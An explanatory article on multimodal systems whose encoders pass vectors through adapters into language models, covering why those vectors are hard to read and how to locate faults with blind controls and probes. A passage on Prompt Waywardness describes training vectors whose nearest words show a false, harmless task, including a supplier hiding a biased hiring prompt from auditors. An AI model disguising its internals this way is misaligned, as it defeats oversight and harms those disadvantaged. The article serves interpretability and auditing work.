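# Debugging and overseeing language models that receive vectors from specialist encoders

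## How a specialist encoder is attached to a language model

Systems that answer questions about photographs, recordings, proteins or the spectra of stars often contain an ordinary language model, which takes in and produces text, joined to a second network that handles the other kind of data. This second network, called a specialist encoder, is trained on one kind of data and turns an input into a list of vectors (ordered lists of numbers). Developers train an adapter, usually a small part, to convert the encoder's output into vectors the language model can take in. Researchers also call the adapter a connector, a projector, a bridge or a modality adapter. A grafted system consists of an encoder, an adapter and a language model that developers have joined after separate training.

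Grafting saves a lot of training because the encoder and the language model already exist. But it also makes the system's errors harder to trace and its decisions harder to check, because the adapter passes on numbers that people can't read instead of text. Many of the best-documented designs are for images, so an image is the easiest input to follow through the system.

### Tokens, embeddings and hidden states

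A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The language model then looks up a stored vector for each token, called the token embedding. The word "dog" has the same token embedding in every sentence. The width of the model, d, is the count of numbers in each embedding. It is often around 4,000 for language models with seven or eight billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

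The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention adds a weighted mixture of information from earlier positions to each position's vector, and a small network transforms the result. The vector at position i after layer ℓ is called a hidden state, written $h_i^{(\ell)}$. Unlike token embeddings, hidden states depend on context, so after some layers the vector at "bank" differs between a sentence about rivers and one about loans. After the final layer, an output layer converts the hidden state at the last position into a score for every entry in the vocabulary. The model uses these scores to select the next token, adds it to the text and runs again.

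The layers apply the same multiplications to any list of d numbers, whether or not it is one of the stored embeddings, and grafting relies on this.

### The path of one image

LLaVA-1.5 is the standard small example. In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built it from the language model Vicuna and the image encoder of CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI had trained to match pictures with their captions. The encoder divides a picture of 336 by 336 pixels into a grid of 24 by 24 square patches. It produces one vector per patch, 576 in all (*Imp*, 2024), and each vector has 1,024 numbers. The encoder has its own attention layers, so the vector for a patch also carries information from elsewhere in the picture.

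The adapter then applies one function to each of these vectors separately. In the notation of Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*, whose own subject is a way of describing such vectors by comparing them with words in real sentences, the step is

$$p_i = \mathrm{proj}(v_i)$$

where $v_i$ is the encoder's vector for patch i and $p_i$ has the width of the language model. In LLaVA-1.5 the function is a two-layer feed-forward network: it multiplies $v_i$ by a matrix of 4,096 by 1,024 numbers, applies a simple non-linear function to each result, and multiplies again by a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096. That comes to about 21 million trained numbers, very few beside the 7 or 13 billion of the language model.

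Each $p_i$ is an adapter vector, a vector that leaves the adapter and enters the language model in the place of a word. People who write about images call it a visual token, although no vocabulary entry corresponds to it. The system puts the adapter vectors and the token embeddings of the user's question into one sequence,

$$x = [p_1, \dots, p_{T_v}, e_1, \dots, e_{T_t}]$$

with $T_v$ adapter vectors and $T_t$ word vectors. A ten-token question about one picture gives LLaVA-1.5 a sequence of 586 positions, and words fill only the last ten. From there on the language model treats all positions alike. Attention carries information from the image positions to the word positions, and each adapter vector itself turns into a series of hidden states, one per layer.

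The adapter vectors become useful only through training. Developers run images with known captions or answers through the system and adjust the adapter so that the language model assigns the correct next words a higher probability. For LLaVA-1.5, they first trained only the adapter on 558,000 image-text pairs, then trained the adapter and the language model together on 665,000 examples of questions and instructions. Both stages together took about 26 hours on eight A100 processors. The objective in both stages scores the output words and contains no term that would pull an adapter vector towards the embedding of a word that describes its patch, or make it legible in any other way.

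### Three kinds of adapter

A feed-forward network like LLaVA's keeps one vector per patch. A common variant also shortens the sequence. In Alibaba's *Qwen3-VL* models, as in the earlier Qwen2.5-VL models, a two-layer network combines the encoder's vectors for four neighbouring patches into one (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). In both variants, each adapter vector corresponds to a known region of the picture.

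That correspondence disappears in the query-based resampler. The best-known example is the Q-Former, introduced by Li, Li and colleagues (2023) in *BLIP-2*. A resampler starts from a fixed set of trained vectors, called queries. Each query uses attention to collect a weighted mixture of the encoder's output, and the resulting vectors become the adapter's output. Their number is the same whatever the size of the image. BLIP-2 has 32 queries of 768 numbers each, and a further matrix converts them to the width of the language model. One of the encoders in the paper produces 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers for each picture, so the queries keep less than a tenth as many numbers. Li and colleagues intended this bottleneck to retain the visual information most relevant to text. They trained the Q-Former's 188 million parameters first against captions, without the language model, and then with the language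 model connected. They kept both the encoder and the language model frozen (their parameters unchanged) throughout. Since any query can draw on any part of the picture, an investigator cannot point to the patch that a given adapter vector describes.

The third design gives the language model access to image vectors through new cross-attention layers, rather than putting them into the sequence. DeepMind's *Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022) inserted these layers between the existing layers of a language model. In them, the hidden states of the words draw information from 64 image vectors that a resampler supplies. Each new layer multiplies its contribution by tanh(α), and α starts at zero, so before training the combined system gives exactly the output of the original language model. *Flamingo* kept the encoder and the old layers frozen and trained the resampler and the new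 layers from scratch. The largest Flamingo has 10.2 billion trained parameters, by the count in the BLIP-2 paper, far more than the other designs. With this design, an investigator has to look in different places, because the picture's content enters at many depths and occupies no positions of its own in the text.

Comparisons between the designs do not all agree. In their ablations, Alayrac and colleagues found that the resampler worked better than a feed-forward network within the cross-attention design. Fang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLaVA-UHD v4*, found the reverse for vectors that enter the input sequence. They kept the encoder, the language model, the training recipe and the number of adapter vectors the same. With a fourfold reduction in vectors and eight million training examples, the feed-forward adapter averaged 71.7 on eight benchmarks and the resampler 64.8. The gap shrank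 to 0.4 points with a sixteenfold reduction and 16 million examples, but the feed-forward adapter always had the higher average. They attribute the gap to spatial layout, which the feed-forward design preserves and the resampler has to learn. *What matters when building vision-language models?* (2024) compares cross-attention with the input-sequence design, allowing light additional training of the language model in both cases, and reports better average scores for the input-sequence design. The resampler can still save vectors, since *Building and better understanding vision-language models* (2024) reports that 64 per image were enough for most tasks, except those that require reading a lot of text in the picture.

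Some recent systems combine the routes. Qwen3-VL places adapter vectors in the input sequence and adds more image vectors, taken from other depths of the encoder, to the hidden states in the first three layers of the language model (*Counting Circuits*, 2026). This method is called DeepStack, and there is more than one version. According to *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026), the vectors added inside the language model carry extra high-resolution crops of the picture in the original version, but cover the same grid as the input vectors in Qwen3-VL. Saving only the input sequence of such a system therefore leaves out some of what the language model received about the image.

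Auditors also need to know which parts the developers trained after joining them. In BLIP-2, the adapter feeds a language model identical to the published one. For Qwen2.5-VL, *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes a stage in which the encoder, adapter and language model are all trainable. An auditor with a public copy of the original encoder may therefore not have the encoder that runs in the finished system.

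### How much passes through the adapter

*Lost in Embeddings* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) lists the sizes before and after the adapter for three open systems. The totals in the fourth column are calculated by multiplying those sizes.

| System and adapter | Encoder output | Entering the language model | Numbers entering | Adapter parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, feed-forward | 576 vectors of 1,024 | 576 vectors of 4,096 | 2,359,296 | 21 million |
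| Idefics2, resampler | 576 vectors of 1,152 | 64 vectors of 4,096 | 262,144 | 743 million |
| Qwen2.5-VL, feed-forward with merging | 576 vectors of 1,280 | 144 vectors of 3,584 | 516,096 | 45 million |

LLaVA's language model thus receives one picture as about 2.36 million numbers, about seven times the 338,688 in the picture itself (336 by 336 pixels with three colour values each). The increase adds no information, because the adapter computes all its outputs from the encoder's 589,824 numbers, which the encoder computes from the pixels. The other two adapters output fewer numbers than they receive. None of these totals measures how much usable detail survives, since a short vector can hold more of what matters than a long, redundant one.

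### Moving an encoder to another language model

An encoder trained with one language model can, within limits, be moved to another. In *Zero-Shot Vision Encoder Grafting via LLM Surrogates*, Yue, Singla and colleagues (2025) wanted to avoid the expense of training an encoder with Llama-70B, a 70-billion-parameter language model from Meta. They trained it with a smaller surrogate model, then moved it to Llama-70B.

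To build the surrogate, the researchers looked for the depth at which the model's prediction begins to settle. For 300 text samples, they applied the output layer to the hidden states after every layer and measured how far the resulting probabilities were from the final ones. In Llama-70B, the curves for the samples come together at about layer 40 of 80 and then converge on the final answer. The researchers kept the layers before that point and the last layer, and replaced the 39 in between with a single retrained layer, which left a surrogate with 37 billion parameters. They trained an adapter along with the replacement layer, froze the surrogate, and trained the encoder and the adapter on image questions. Then they connected both to the full Llama-70B without further training.

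The transplant worked, but better on some benchmarks than on others. On POPE, which asks whether an object is in a picture, the transplanted encoder gave 87.0 percent accuracy, against 84.8 for a Llama-70B that the team had trained on images in the ordinary way. On VizWiz, a set of questions from blind and low-vision people, it scored 40.0 against 53.0. Averaged over all the benchmarks, the transplant did about as well as ordinary training on 30 percent of the data. It was more effective as a starting point for further training. Yue and colleagues needed 19.17 hours on 128 processors where the ordinary method took 34.79, about 45 percent less, and got a higher average score. They name the size of the surrogate, which is still half that of its target, as the method's main limitation.

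A control experiment on the smaller Llama-3B shows that the transfer depends on leaving the early layers unchanged. When the researchers did so, POPE accuracy rose from 70.4 percent on the surrogate to 80.1 percent on the full model. When they also trained some of the early layers, accuracy on the surrogate was higher, at 84.4 percent, but it fell to 22.3 percent on the full model. Random guessing would score about 50 percent on yes-or-no questions, so the full model probably often gave no usable answer. Adapter vectors therefore fit the early layers they were trained with, and a team that retrains those layers under an existing encoder should expect to test the two together again.

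Connecting an encoder to an unrelated language model requires a new adapter, but a small one can be enough even for the largest models. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) connected the frozen image encoder of Kimi K2.6 to GLM-5.2, a frozen text-only model with 743 billion parameters, by training an adapter with 50 million. They initialized it from an existing adapter for Kimi's own language model, using a linear map fitted between the two language models' token embeddings. Similar maps to models of the Qwen3 family left 77 to 89 percent of the squared error unexplained, so the embedding spaces of two model families are far from interchangeable and the adapter still needed training. The finished GLM-5.2 system scored 56.8 percent on MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions with images, while the same model scored 42.3 percent without the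 images. Such a system would therefore get many of its correct answers without the picture, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the adapter vectors carried the right content.

### What a developer or an auditor can see

In one error that Li and colleagues examine in their study of adapters, LLaVA was given a photograph from the VizWiz collection with the question "What is the fifth number?" and wrongly answered "18". The encoder may have produced vectors that did not distinguish the digits, the adapter may have lost that distinction, or the language model may have received all the digits and selected the wrong one. Each fault needs a different repair, but a developer who has only the photograph, the question and the answer cannot tell which one occurred.

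A developer with full access to the system can save all the intermediate values: 589,824 numbers from the encoder, 2.36 million from the adapter, and another 2.36 million at the image positions after every layer of the language model. An outside auditor may not have access to these values. If the first stage had passed on a written list of the digits, either of them could have compared it with the photograph and, in a few seconds, found the mistake or ruled that stage out. They can't check the saved vectors this way until someone has a method for turning them into a description, and some reason to trust it.

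## Why the vectors cannot be read directly

People who call adapter vectors unreadable may be making any of three claims, and the evidence for them differs.

The raw numbers in an encoder's vector mean nothing to a person, and the same is true of token embeddings. Nobody could recognise "dog" from the numbers in its embedding. An investigator knows what they stand for only because the vocabulary lists the word next to them.

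Another claim is that no such list exists for adapter vectors. The adapter computes new vectors for every picture, and these almost never match a stored embedding. Measurements of the distance between adapter vectors and token embeddings support this claim, but they do not show whether a different reference set would work better.

Most importantly for an auditor, a description found by looking up similar vectors may not be faithful, meaning that it may not match the information the language model acts on. Distances between vectors can't establish whether a description is faithful. The relevant experiments replace a vector with its description, or train vectors so that their descriptions are false.

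Much of the evidence comes from soft prompts. A soft prompt is a short series of vectors that developers train directly and put in front of the user's text so that a frozen language model performs some task, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative. Like adapter vectors, soft prompts enter the model in place of words, but they stay the same for every input. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (Patel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes three measures of whether a soft prompt's nearest words are faithful to it: the distance between the vectors and the words, the difference between the outputs they produce, and the difference in task performance. It distinguishes faithfulness from scrutability, which is whether the words make sense to a person, so a sensible sentence can still be unfaithful.

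### Training rewards the answer

Adapter training scores only the output words, so it does not favor legible vectors over illegible ones. Inputs could therefore be unreadable even if every vector had to be the embedding of a real word. Patel and colleagues worked with RLPrompt, a method that searches for prompts made of ordinary vocabulary entries. For classifying film reviews with a small language model, it found the prompt "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly", which gave 81 percent accuracy even though a reader would not guess the task from those words.

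The researchers then added a reward for text to which a larger language model, GPT2-XL, assigns high probability, as a stand-in for readability. Accuracy fell to 71 percent, and the prompt became "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely". When they rewarded only probability, accuracy fell to 50 percent, no better than guessing. The models were tiny and probability is a crude measure of readability, so the size of the trade-off is weak evidence about current systems. But some of the unreadability seems to come from what training rewards, whatever form the input takes.

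### Between and beyond the token embeddings

The adapter in LLaVA-1.5 can output any point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and only about 32,000 of those points correspond to entries in the model's vocabulary. Patel and colleagues suggest that the nearest word to a soft-prompt vector is usually far away, so replacing the vector with that word loses a lot of information. They also suggest that a language model trained only on text may behave irregularly at points between words, because its training never included them. This second problem applies less to LLaVA-1.5, whose developers trained the language model on adapter vectors in the second stage, but that training did not label what each vector means.

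Researchers usually measure closeness by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) compares 10,000 adapter vectors from each of three LLaVA-type models with the token embeddings and reports cosines tightly concentrated near zero. On its own, this is weak evidence that the vectors don't match words, since even a vector that matched one word perfectly would be nearly at right angles to thousands of others. Each vector's closest match is more informative, and *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) reports that for most patches its cosine is only about 0.1. As a rough comparison, the closest of 32,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions would typically reach about 0.065.

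Adapter vectors also differ from token embeddings in length. Li, Xue and colleagues (2025) found in *The Unseen Bias* that adapter vectors in LLaVA-1.5 have an average length of about 40, while token embeddings average 1.08. In Qwen2.5-VL the figures are 57 and 0.86. The gap is smaller in KimiVL and GLM-4.1V, where adapter vectors are between five and six times as long as token embeddings. If a vector has length 40 and the embeddings have length 1, the straight-line distance to any word is between 39 and 41, so it hardly separates a good match from a bad one. Cosine similarity avoids this problem because it ignores length.

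Any cosine-based lens would give identical readings for two adapter vectors that differ only in length, but the language model could still process them differently. In most current models, each layer rescales a copy of the vector to a standard length, computes an update from the copy, and adds the update to the original. The update is about the same size for a long vector as for a short one, so it changes the direction of a long vector less. An update of length 1 at a right angle turns a vector of length 1 by 45 degrees, and a vector of length 40 by 1.4 degrees. Li, Xue and their co-authors measured this effect in several systems and found that hidden states at image positions change direction more slowly from layer to layer than those at word positions.

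### Several attributes in one vector

The vector for a patch that shows a dog's ear may also carry the ear's colour, its texture and something about the rest of the picture. *A More Word-like Image Tokenization for MLLMs* (2026) traces this mixture to the encoder's attention layers, where the vectors of different patches become more alike with depth. An ordinary adapter passes the mixture on to the language model. Text tokens, by contrast, start to mix only inside the language model.

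In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) tested how much text one input vector can hold. They put a separate trainable vector in front of each text, kept the language model frozen, and adjusted the vector for up to 5,000 steps so that the model would predict every token of that text. They counted a text length as successful if the model predicted more than 99 percent of the tokens correctly when given the correct preceding tokens at each step.

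The theoretical limit is

$$L \le \frac{d \times b}{\log_2 |V|}$$

where d is the count of numbers in the vector, b the bits per number and |V| the size of the vocabulary. For Llama-3.1-8B, with 4,096 numbers of 16 bits and 128,256 vocabulary entries, that comes to about 3,860 tokens. Kuratov and colleagues reached 1,568 tokens with passages from books and 792 with randomly chosen words. The random words are the better test, because the language model can't guess them from context and has to get them from the vector.

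*Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov et al., 2026) showed that the headline figure does not hold when the model generates the text by itself. The 1,568-token vectors then reproduced only about 40 percent of the tokens on average, because one early mistake disrupts everything after it. When the researchers lengthened the text one token at a time and required exact reproduction, it still succeeded up to an average of 1,438 tokens.

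A vector that makes a model reproduce a text doesn't necessarily make the text's content usable. Tarasov and colleagues tested this on HellaSwag, where a model chooses the right continuation for a passage. When they put a vector in front of the passage it had been fitted to, accuracy fell from 62 to 41 percent, even though the model could still read the passage. On another test, where the model had to write its answer, accuracy dropped almost to zero, while a random vector did little harm. They conclude that these vectors steer the model in a brittle way and don't encode meaning that it can use flexibly.

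A patch vector may not hold a thousand words, because an adapter computes its vectors in one pass and has to work on pictures that were not in its training data. Given the capacity results, though, a one-word label does not show that a vector contains nothing else.

Vectors with the same function can lie far apart, so a dictionary with one entry per meaning would miss most of them. Kuratov and colleagues fitted several vectors to the same 64-token text from different random starting points. Hardly any two had a cosine similarity above 0.8, and the similarities overlapped heavily with those between vectors for different texts. Points on the straight line between two successful vectors produced errors.

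### How a nearest word can mislead

The opposite also happens: vectors close to the same word can do different jobs. Suppose that a vocabulary has only two words, "dog" at (1, 0) and "cat" at (0, 1), and that an adapter outputs the vectors (0.9, 0.3) and (0.9, −0.3) for two pictures. The cosine with "dog" is

$$\frac{0.9}{\sqrt{0.9^2 + 0.3^2}} \approx 0.95$$

for both of them. Nearest-token lookup, the lens that compares a vector with the token embeddings, therefore returns "dog" twice, with a high score each time. Now suppose that a later layer ignores the first coordinate and reads the second. It receives 0.3 from one picture and −0.3 from the other, and treats them as opposites. The label "dog" may be correct in both cases, and it still leaves out the one thing that this layer uses.

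In this toy vocabulary, an investigator could find the difference between the two vectors by looking further down the list, because "cat" scores 0.32 for one and −0.32 for the other. With thousands of dimensions, the difference may lie along a direction that isn't close to any word. The square of the cosine gives the share of a vector's squared length that lies along the word's direction. That share is 90 percent in the example, but only 1 percent for a real patch vector whose best match has a cosine of 0.1.

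### Early readings and Prompt Waywardness

The first attempts to read soft prompts used nearest-token lookup and gave mixed results. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, found that the five words nearest to a trained vector usually had related meanings. About a fifth of the questions in one yes-or-no set were about nature or science, and prompts for that set often had neighbours such as "science" and "technology". But the words made little sense when read as a sequence. Bailey and colleagues later disputed that soft prompts are word-like at all. According to *Prompts have evil twins* (2023), they found that the vectors fall outside the distribution of the token embeddings. Mokady and colleagues tried the same lookup on image vectors in 2021, but Krojer and colleagues note that the 2021 work showed only examples, and from only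 one or two models.

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, then asked whether a soft prompt could perform one task while its nearest words described something else. They used GPT-2 Large, a language model with 774 million parameters, and five classification tasks. As target texts they chose 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 sentences from a large text collection, 62 in all and none of them relevant. For each task and each text, they trained a prompt p to minimise

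$$\ell'(p) = \ell(p) + \gamma \, \frac{\lVert p - e(t) \rVert^2}{L}$$

Here ℓ(p) is the error on the task, e(t) is the sequence of token embeddings for the target text t, and L is the length of the prompt. The last term penalizes moving away from the irrelevant text, and γ, which they set to 0.01, controls its weight. They started every search at the embeddings of the target text. Afterwards they looked up the word nearest to each trained vector and measured the overlap with the target.

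| Task | Accuracy without penalty (%) | Accuracy with penalty (%) | Relative loss (%) | Word overlap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, film reviews in two classes | 92.4 | 91.9 | 0.6 | 98.1 |
| SST-5, film reviews in five classes | 50.3 | 49.3 | 2.0 | 94.2 |
| AGNews, topics of news items | 88.1 | 87.3 | 0.8 | 97.4 |
| Subj, subjective or objective sentences | 90.5 | 89.2 | 1.5 | 95.9 |
| TREC, type of answer a question calls for | 88.0 | 86.0 | 2.3 | 86.1 |

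Khashabi and colleagues used a penalty to tie prompt vectors to irrelevant text, which reduced accuracy by less than 2 percent on average across five tasks. The words nearest to the vectors matched at least 94 percent of that text on every task except TREC, where they matched 86 percent. One prompt classified film reviews as well as an unconstrained prompt did, even though its nearest words formed a line of computer code. Prompts tied to a true description of the task did no better than those tied to irrelevant text, with an average loss of about 1.5 percent in both cases.

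Their explanation resembles the two-dimensional example. Each word has a region of the space, the set of points closer to it than to any other word, and that region contains infinitely many vectors. The prompt passes through every layer of the network, so small differences within a region can have large effects on the output. Consistent with this, the loss on SST-2 shrank from 1.2 percent in the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.2 percent in the largest. Short prompts were more constrained, and with only four vectors the overlap stayed below 60 percent.

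### Whether ordinary adapters mislead in this way

Khashabi and colleagues showed that misleading vectors exist and are easy to find on purpose. But nobody trains an ordinary adapter with a penalty that pulls its output towards a false description, or starts it from one. Their experiment therefore doesn't estimate how often misleading vectors arise by accident, and it used one family of models that is now several generations old.

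Soft prompts trained in the usual way show a milder failure. Patel and colleagues report that replacing such a prompt with its nearest words loses all the improvement the prompt brought. These words leave out what the language model was using, but they are mostly gibberish, so they are unlikely to mislead anyone.

The vectors may also contain information that a better method could find. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, copied the hidden states of a soft prompt into a second prompt that leads the model to describe the task. The descriptions were often accurate, and they became more faithful as the soft prompt got better at its task. In some cases they also revealed biased features that accompanied biased predictions. Reading soft prompts was still not routine in 2026, when *Learning to Translate from Soft to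 Hard LLM Prompts* (2026) stated that no dedicated translator model could yet do it reliably.

Evidence also comes from ordinary grafted systems, though it concerns a different measurement, the similarity between hidden states at image and word positions. Researchers often take a rise in this similarity as a sign that a language model is absorbing the picture. Wang, Wang and Ding (2026), in *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested this on 13 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters by replacing every adapter vector with random noise of the same length. Accuracy on a benchmark of image questions fell by 38 to 50 percentage points, but four standard similarity scores did not reliably distinguish the noise from the real picture. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the language model's own weights, which push whatever passes through them towards a few common directions.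 Because the scores compare whole sets of hidden states, the result doesn't show that word-by-word readings of adapter vectors are wrong. It does show that a high similarity score doesn't prove a vector carries usable content.

A party under audit could deliberately deceive its auditors if it trained the vectors. Khashabi and colleagues describe a supplier who sells a soft prompt for ranking job applicants. The prompt disadvantages a minority group, but its nearest words describe a harmless task, and the supplier shows customers those words to reassure them. A supplier who trains an adapter could in principle add a similar training penalty, and would have hundreds of vectors per image to work with. None of these experiments tried this on an adapter.

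### The case that the tools were at fault

Krojer and colleagues argue that much of the apparent unreadability of adapter vectors came from comparing them with token embeddings, which carry no context, although the vectors come from an encoder that has already processed a whole picture. They instead compared adapter vectors with hidden states of words in real sentences, taken from several depths of the language model. Even for vectors that had not yet passed through the first layer, the closest matches tended to come from the middle of the model, often layers 8 to 16. Another AI model judged that this method gave relevant words for 68 percent of image vectors, averaged over 15 systems and all layers, compared with 32 percent for nearest-token lookup.

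A critic could reply that the language model supplies the meaning during its own processing. This objection is strong against the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to a hidden state and lists the words it would predict. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) points out that such a list can't separate what the adapter vector already contained from what the language model added. The objection is weaker against matches found at the input, before any layer has run.

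A large collection of words in context can serve as an approximate dictionary, at least for images, so the claim that no dictionary exists looks weaker than it did in 2021. The doubt about faithfulness remains. The judge in these tests saw the picture and decided whether the words fitted the patch, which does not measure whether the language model relied on them, and Krojer and colleagues state that they did not study how the readings affect the system's behaviour. If the lookup returned the correct digit for a patch of the VizWiz photograph, a developer would have good reason to think that the digit had got through the adapter, but would still not know whether the language model used it when it answered "18".

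## Finding whether the encoder, the adapter or the language model failed

A developer can trace a wrong answer in a grafted system by starting with the checks that take the least work. The first is to test whether the answer depended on the picture or recording at all. The developer can then use small classifiers to look for the needed information at each stage, and take further measurements to see what the adapter did to it. Nearly all of these methods need a set of similar cases, because one wrong answer gives too little to measure. For the misread VizWiz photograph, the developer would collect a few hundred photographs of known digits.

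### Checking that the answer depended on the input

In a text-only run, the developer leaves out the picture and its adapter vectors. In a blank run, the developer replaces the real input with a grey image or silence, so the sequence keeps its length. A swap gives the system the input from another question. A shuffle keeps the right adapter vectors but puts them in random order.

If the wrong answer is the same under all these conditions, the input probably didn't influence it. The encoder could still be at fault, because a language model that receives useless vectors may guess from the question.

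Over a whole set of questions, the comparison gives a ratio. Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, tested eight audio systems on three benchmarks with and without the recordings. They define the text-prior rate as

$$R_{TP} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{none}}{\mathrm{Acc}_{full}}$$

where the two accuracies are those without and with the audio. On MMAU, a multiple-choice test about speech, music and other sounds, the systems averaged 68.6 percent with the recordings and 44.6 percent without them, a rate of 65 percent. The averages for the three benchmarks lay between 60 and 72 percent. One MMAU question asks for the source of a "moo" sound, which nobody needs to hear.

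The rate counts lucky guesses, so it exaggerates how much the systems could work out from the text. Random guessing scores 25 percent on MMAU, which alone would produce a rate of 36 percent. Above that level, the systems kept 19.6 of 43.6 points, or 45 percent. But random guessing is also too low a baseline for judging an audio system. In *Robustness assessment of large audio language models in multiple-choice evaluation* (2025), a text-only version of Google's Gemma 3 scored 48.3 percent on MMAU without the audio, beating two of the audio systems in the comparison.

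*MIRAGE* (2026) applies the same ratio to images and reports that four leading models from 2025 kept 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy without the pictures. Such scores reflect the benchmark as much as the system, because a model that could answer from the text may still use the picture when it has one. Questions that can't be answered from the text are more informative. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) reports that the accuracy of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, on 522 visual reasoning tasks fell from 53.6 to 6.6 percent when it was run blind. The blind model passed 67 tasks at least once in three attempts but only four of them every time. Most of the passes were therefore luck, which is why a blind control needs to be run more than once.

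A system can also depend on its encoder more for some kinds of question than for others. *ProtRLSearch* (2026) describes a search agent that accepts protein sequences as well as text. Without the protein input, its accuracy fell from 72.5 to 55.4 percent on one set of protein questions but changed little on biomedical text questions. Foo and colleagues compared the results with and without audio for each question. Depending on the benchmark, the model answered 26 to 40 percent of the questions correctly with or without the audio, and 22 to 30 percent only with it. It answered a smaller group correctly only without the audio, which suggests that the recording distracted the model.

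The choice of control affects the result. *When Silence Matters* (2025) treats silence as one of several irrelevant sounds that might disturb reasoning about text, and Foo and colleagues left the audio out because of evidence that silence changes a model's output. In *TokenSwap* (2026), nine models given white images stayed within one percentage point of their text-only accuracy. But *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans* (2025) reports very different results from three controls on the same task. GPT-4o scored 70.3 percent with no image, 63.3 percent with an empty one and 26.6 percent with an unrelated one. Ovis2-8B scored 48.4 percent with no image and zero with either an empty or an unrelated one.

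When a model scores exactly zero, it is usually worth reading its written answers. In *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026), grey canvases reduced accuracy to zero because the models gave stock replies that were not among the permitted answers. This shows that the models depended on the picture, but it doesn't measure how well they could guess without one. Replies in the wrong format can also invalidate results on real inputs. *BEANS-Next and ROOTS* (2026), which compares real animal recordings with noise of the same duration, reports that in one part of the test the scorer could read only 0.05 percent of one model's multiple-choice replies to real recordings.

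Swapped inputs often push accuracy below the text-only level. *EngIntervene* (2026) tested five models on engineering problems and found that wrong images lowered accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points more than removing the image did. Such a drop is good evidence that images influence the answers, though the system may still miss the details that matter.

Shuffling is informative only for questions that depend on layout. In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) shuffled the image patches before encoding, and LLaVA-1.5's accuracy in recognising objects fell only from 68.1 to 66.5 percent. Accuracy on questions about left and right should fall much more. Shuffling the adapter vectors disrupts less than shuffling the image patches, because the encoder has already mixed information about the surroundings into each vector.

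An auditor who can't save vectors can still ask the system to write down what the input contains. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) reports this check for models that treated a passage differently depending on whether it arrived as text or as a picture of the text. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's transcriptions of the pictures scored above 99 out of 100 for overlap with the original. Misreading the pictures therefore couldn't explain the difference, and the fault was probably in how the model combined the two sources.

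### Probing the same property at every stage

If the input matters and the answer is still wrong, the next step is to find where the information stops being readable. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a known property from a vector. The usual linear probe computes

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{c} \,(w_c \cdot h + b_c)$$

where h is the vector, and each possible answer c has its own trained weights $w_c$ and offset $b_c$. The probe selects the answer with the highest score.

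The developer runs labelled inputs through the system and saves the vectors at the encoder output, the adapter output and a late layer of the language model. For each stage, the developer trains a probe to predict the labelled property from part of the data and tests it on the rest. The developer then asks the complete system to state the same property in words. Chandhok and colleagues did this for several systems, and their results for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 show three patterns.

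| Property | Encoder probe (%) | Adapter probe (%) | Probe on language model output (%) | Written answer (%) | Guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects | 96.8 | 95.8 | 91.1 | 90.2 | 6.6 |
| Dog breed | 91.9 | 88.7 | 25.9 | 19.9 | 6.6 |
| Bird species | 92.2 | 87.3 | 34.1 | 34.6 | 6.6 |
| Number of objects, 1 to 4 | 93.0 | 94.0 | 81.0 | 81.0 | 25.0 |
| Relative position of objects | 50.2 | 51.0 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 25.0 |

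Information about common objects passes through the encoder, adapter and language model with small losses. Information about dog breeds passes through the adapter nearly intact but is almost unreadable at the language model's output. Chandhok and colleagues attribute this to the adapter and language model having little joint training on dog breeds, which make up only 0.17 percent of LLaVA's 665,000 instruction examples. In the related LLaVA-NeXT, increasing the language model from 7 billion to 34 billion parameters raised accuracy on dog breeds from 31.0 to 49.4 percent, still far below the accuracy of the probe on the adapter.

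Relative position shows the reverse, and Chandhok and colleagues blame the encoder, but that conclusion is doubtful. Vicuna, the language model in LLaVA-1.5, scored only 25.6 percent on these questions without the picture, so the complete system must have got most of its advantage from the picture. All the information about the picture came through the encoder and the adapter, so the probes missed some of it. This is probably because the researchers averaged the vectors of all patches before training the probes, which removes most of the layout. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) warns that its own tests of 14 encoders have the same limit, because a failed probe on averaged vectors does not prove that the information is absent.

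The language model can also do some of the visual work itself. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) studied three systems with CLIP encoders and found that the language model could largely recover performance when the image vectors carried less information about their surroundings. A system can therefore give a good answer even when an early probe gives weak results.

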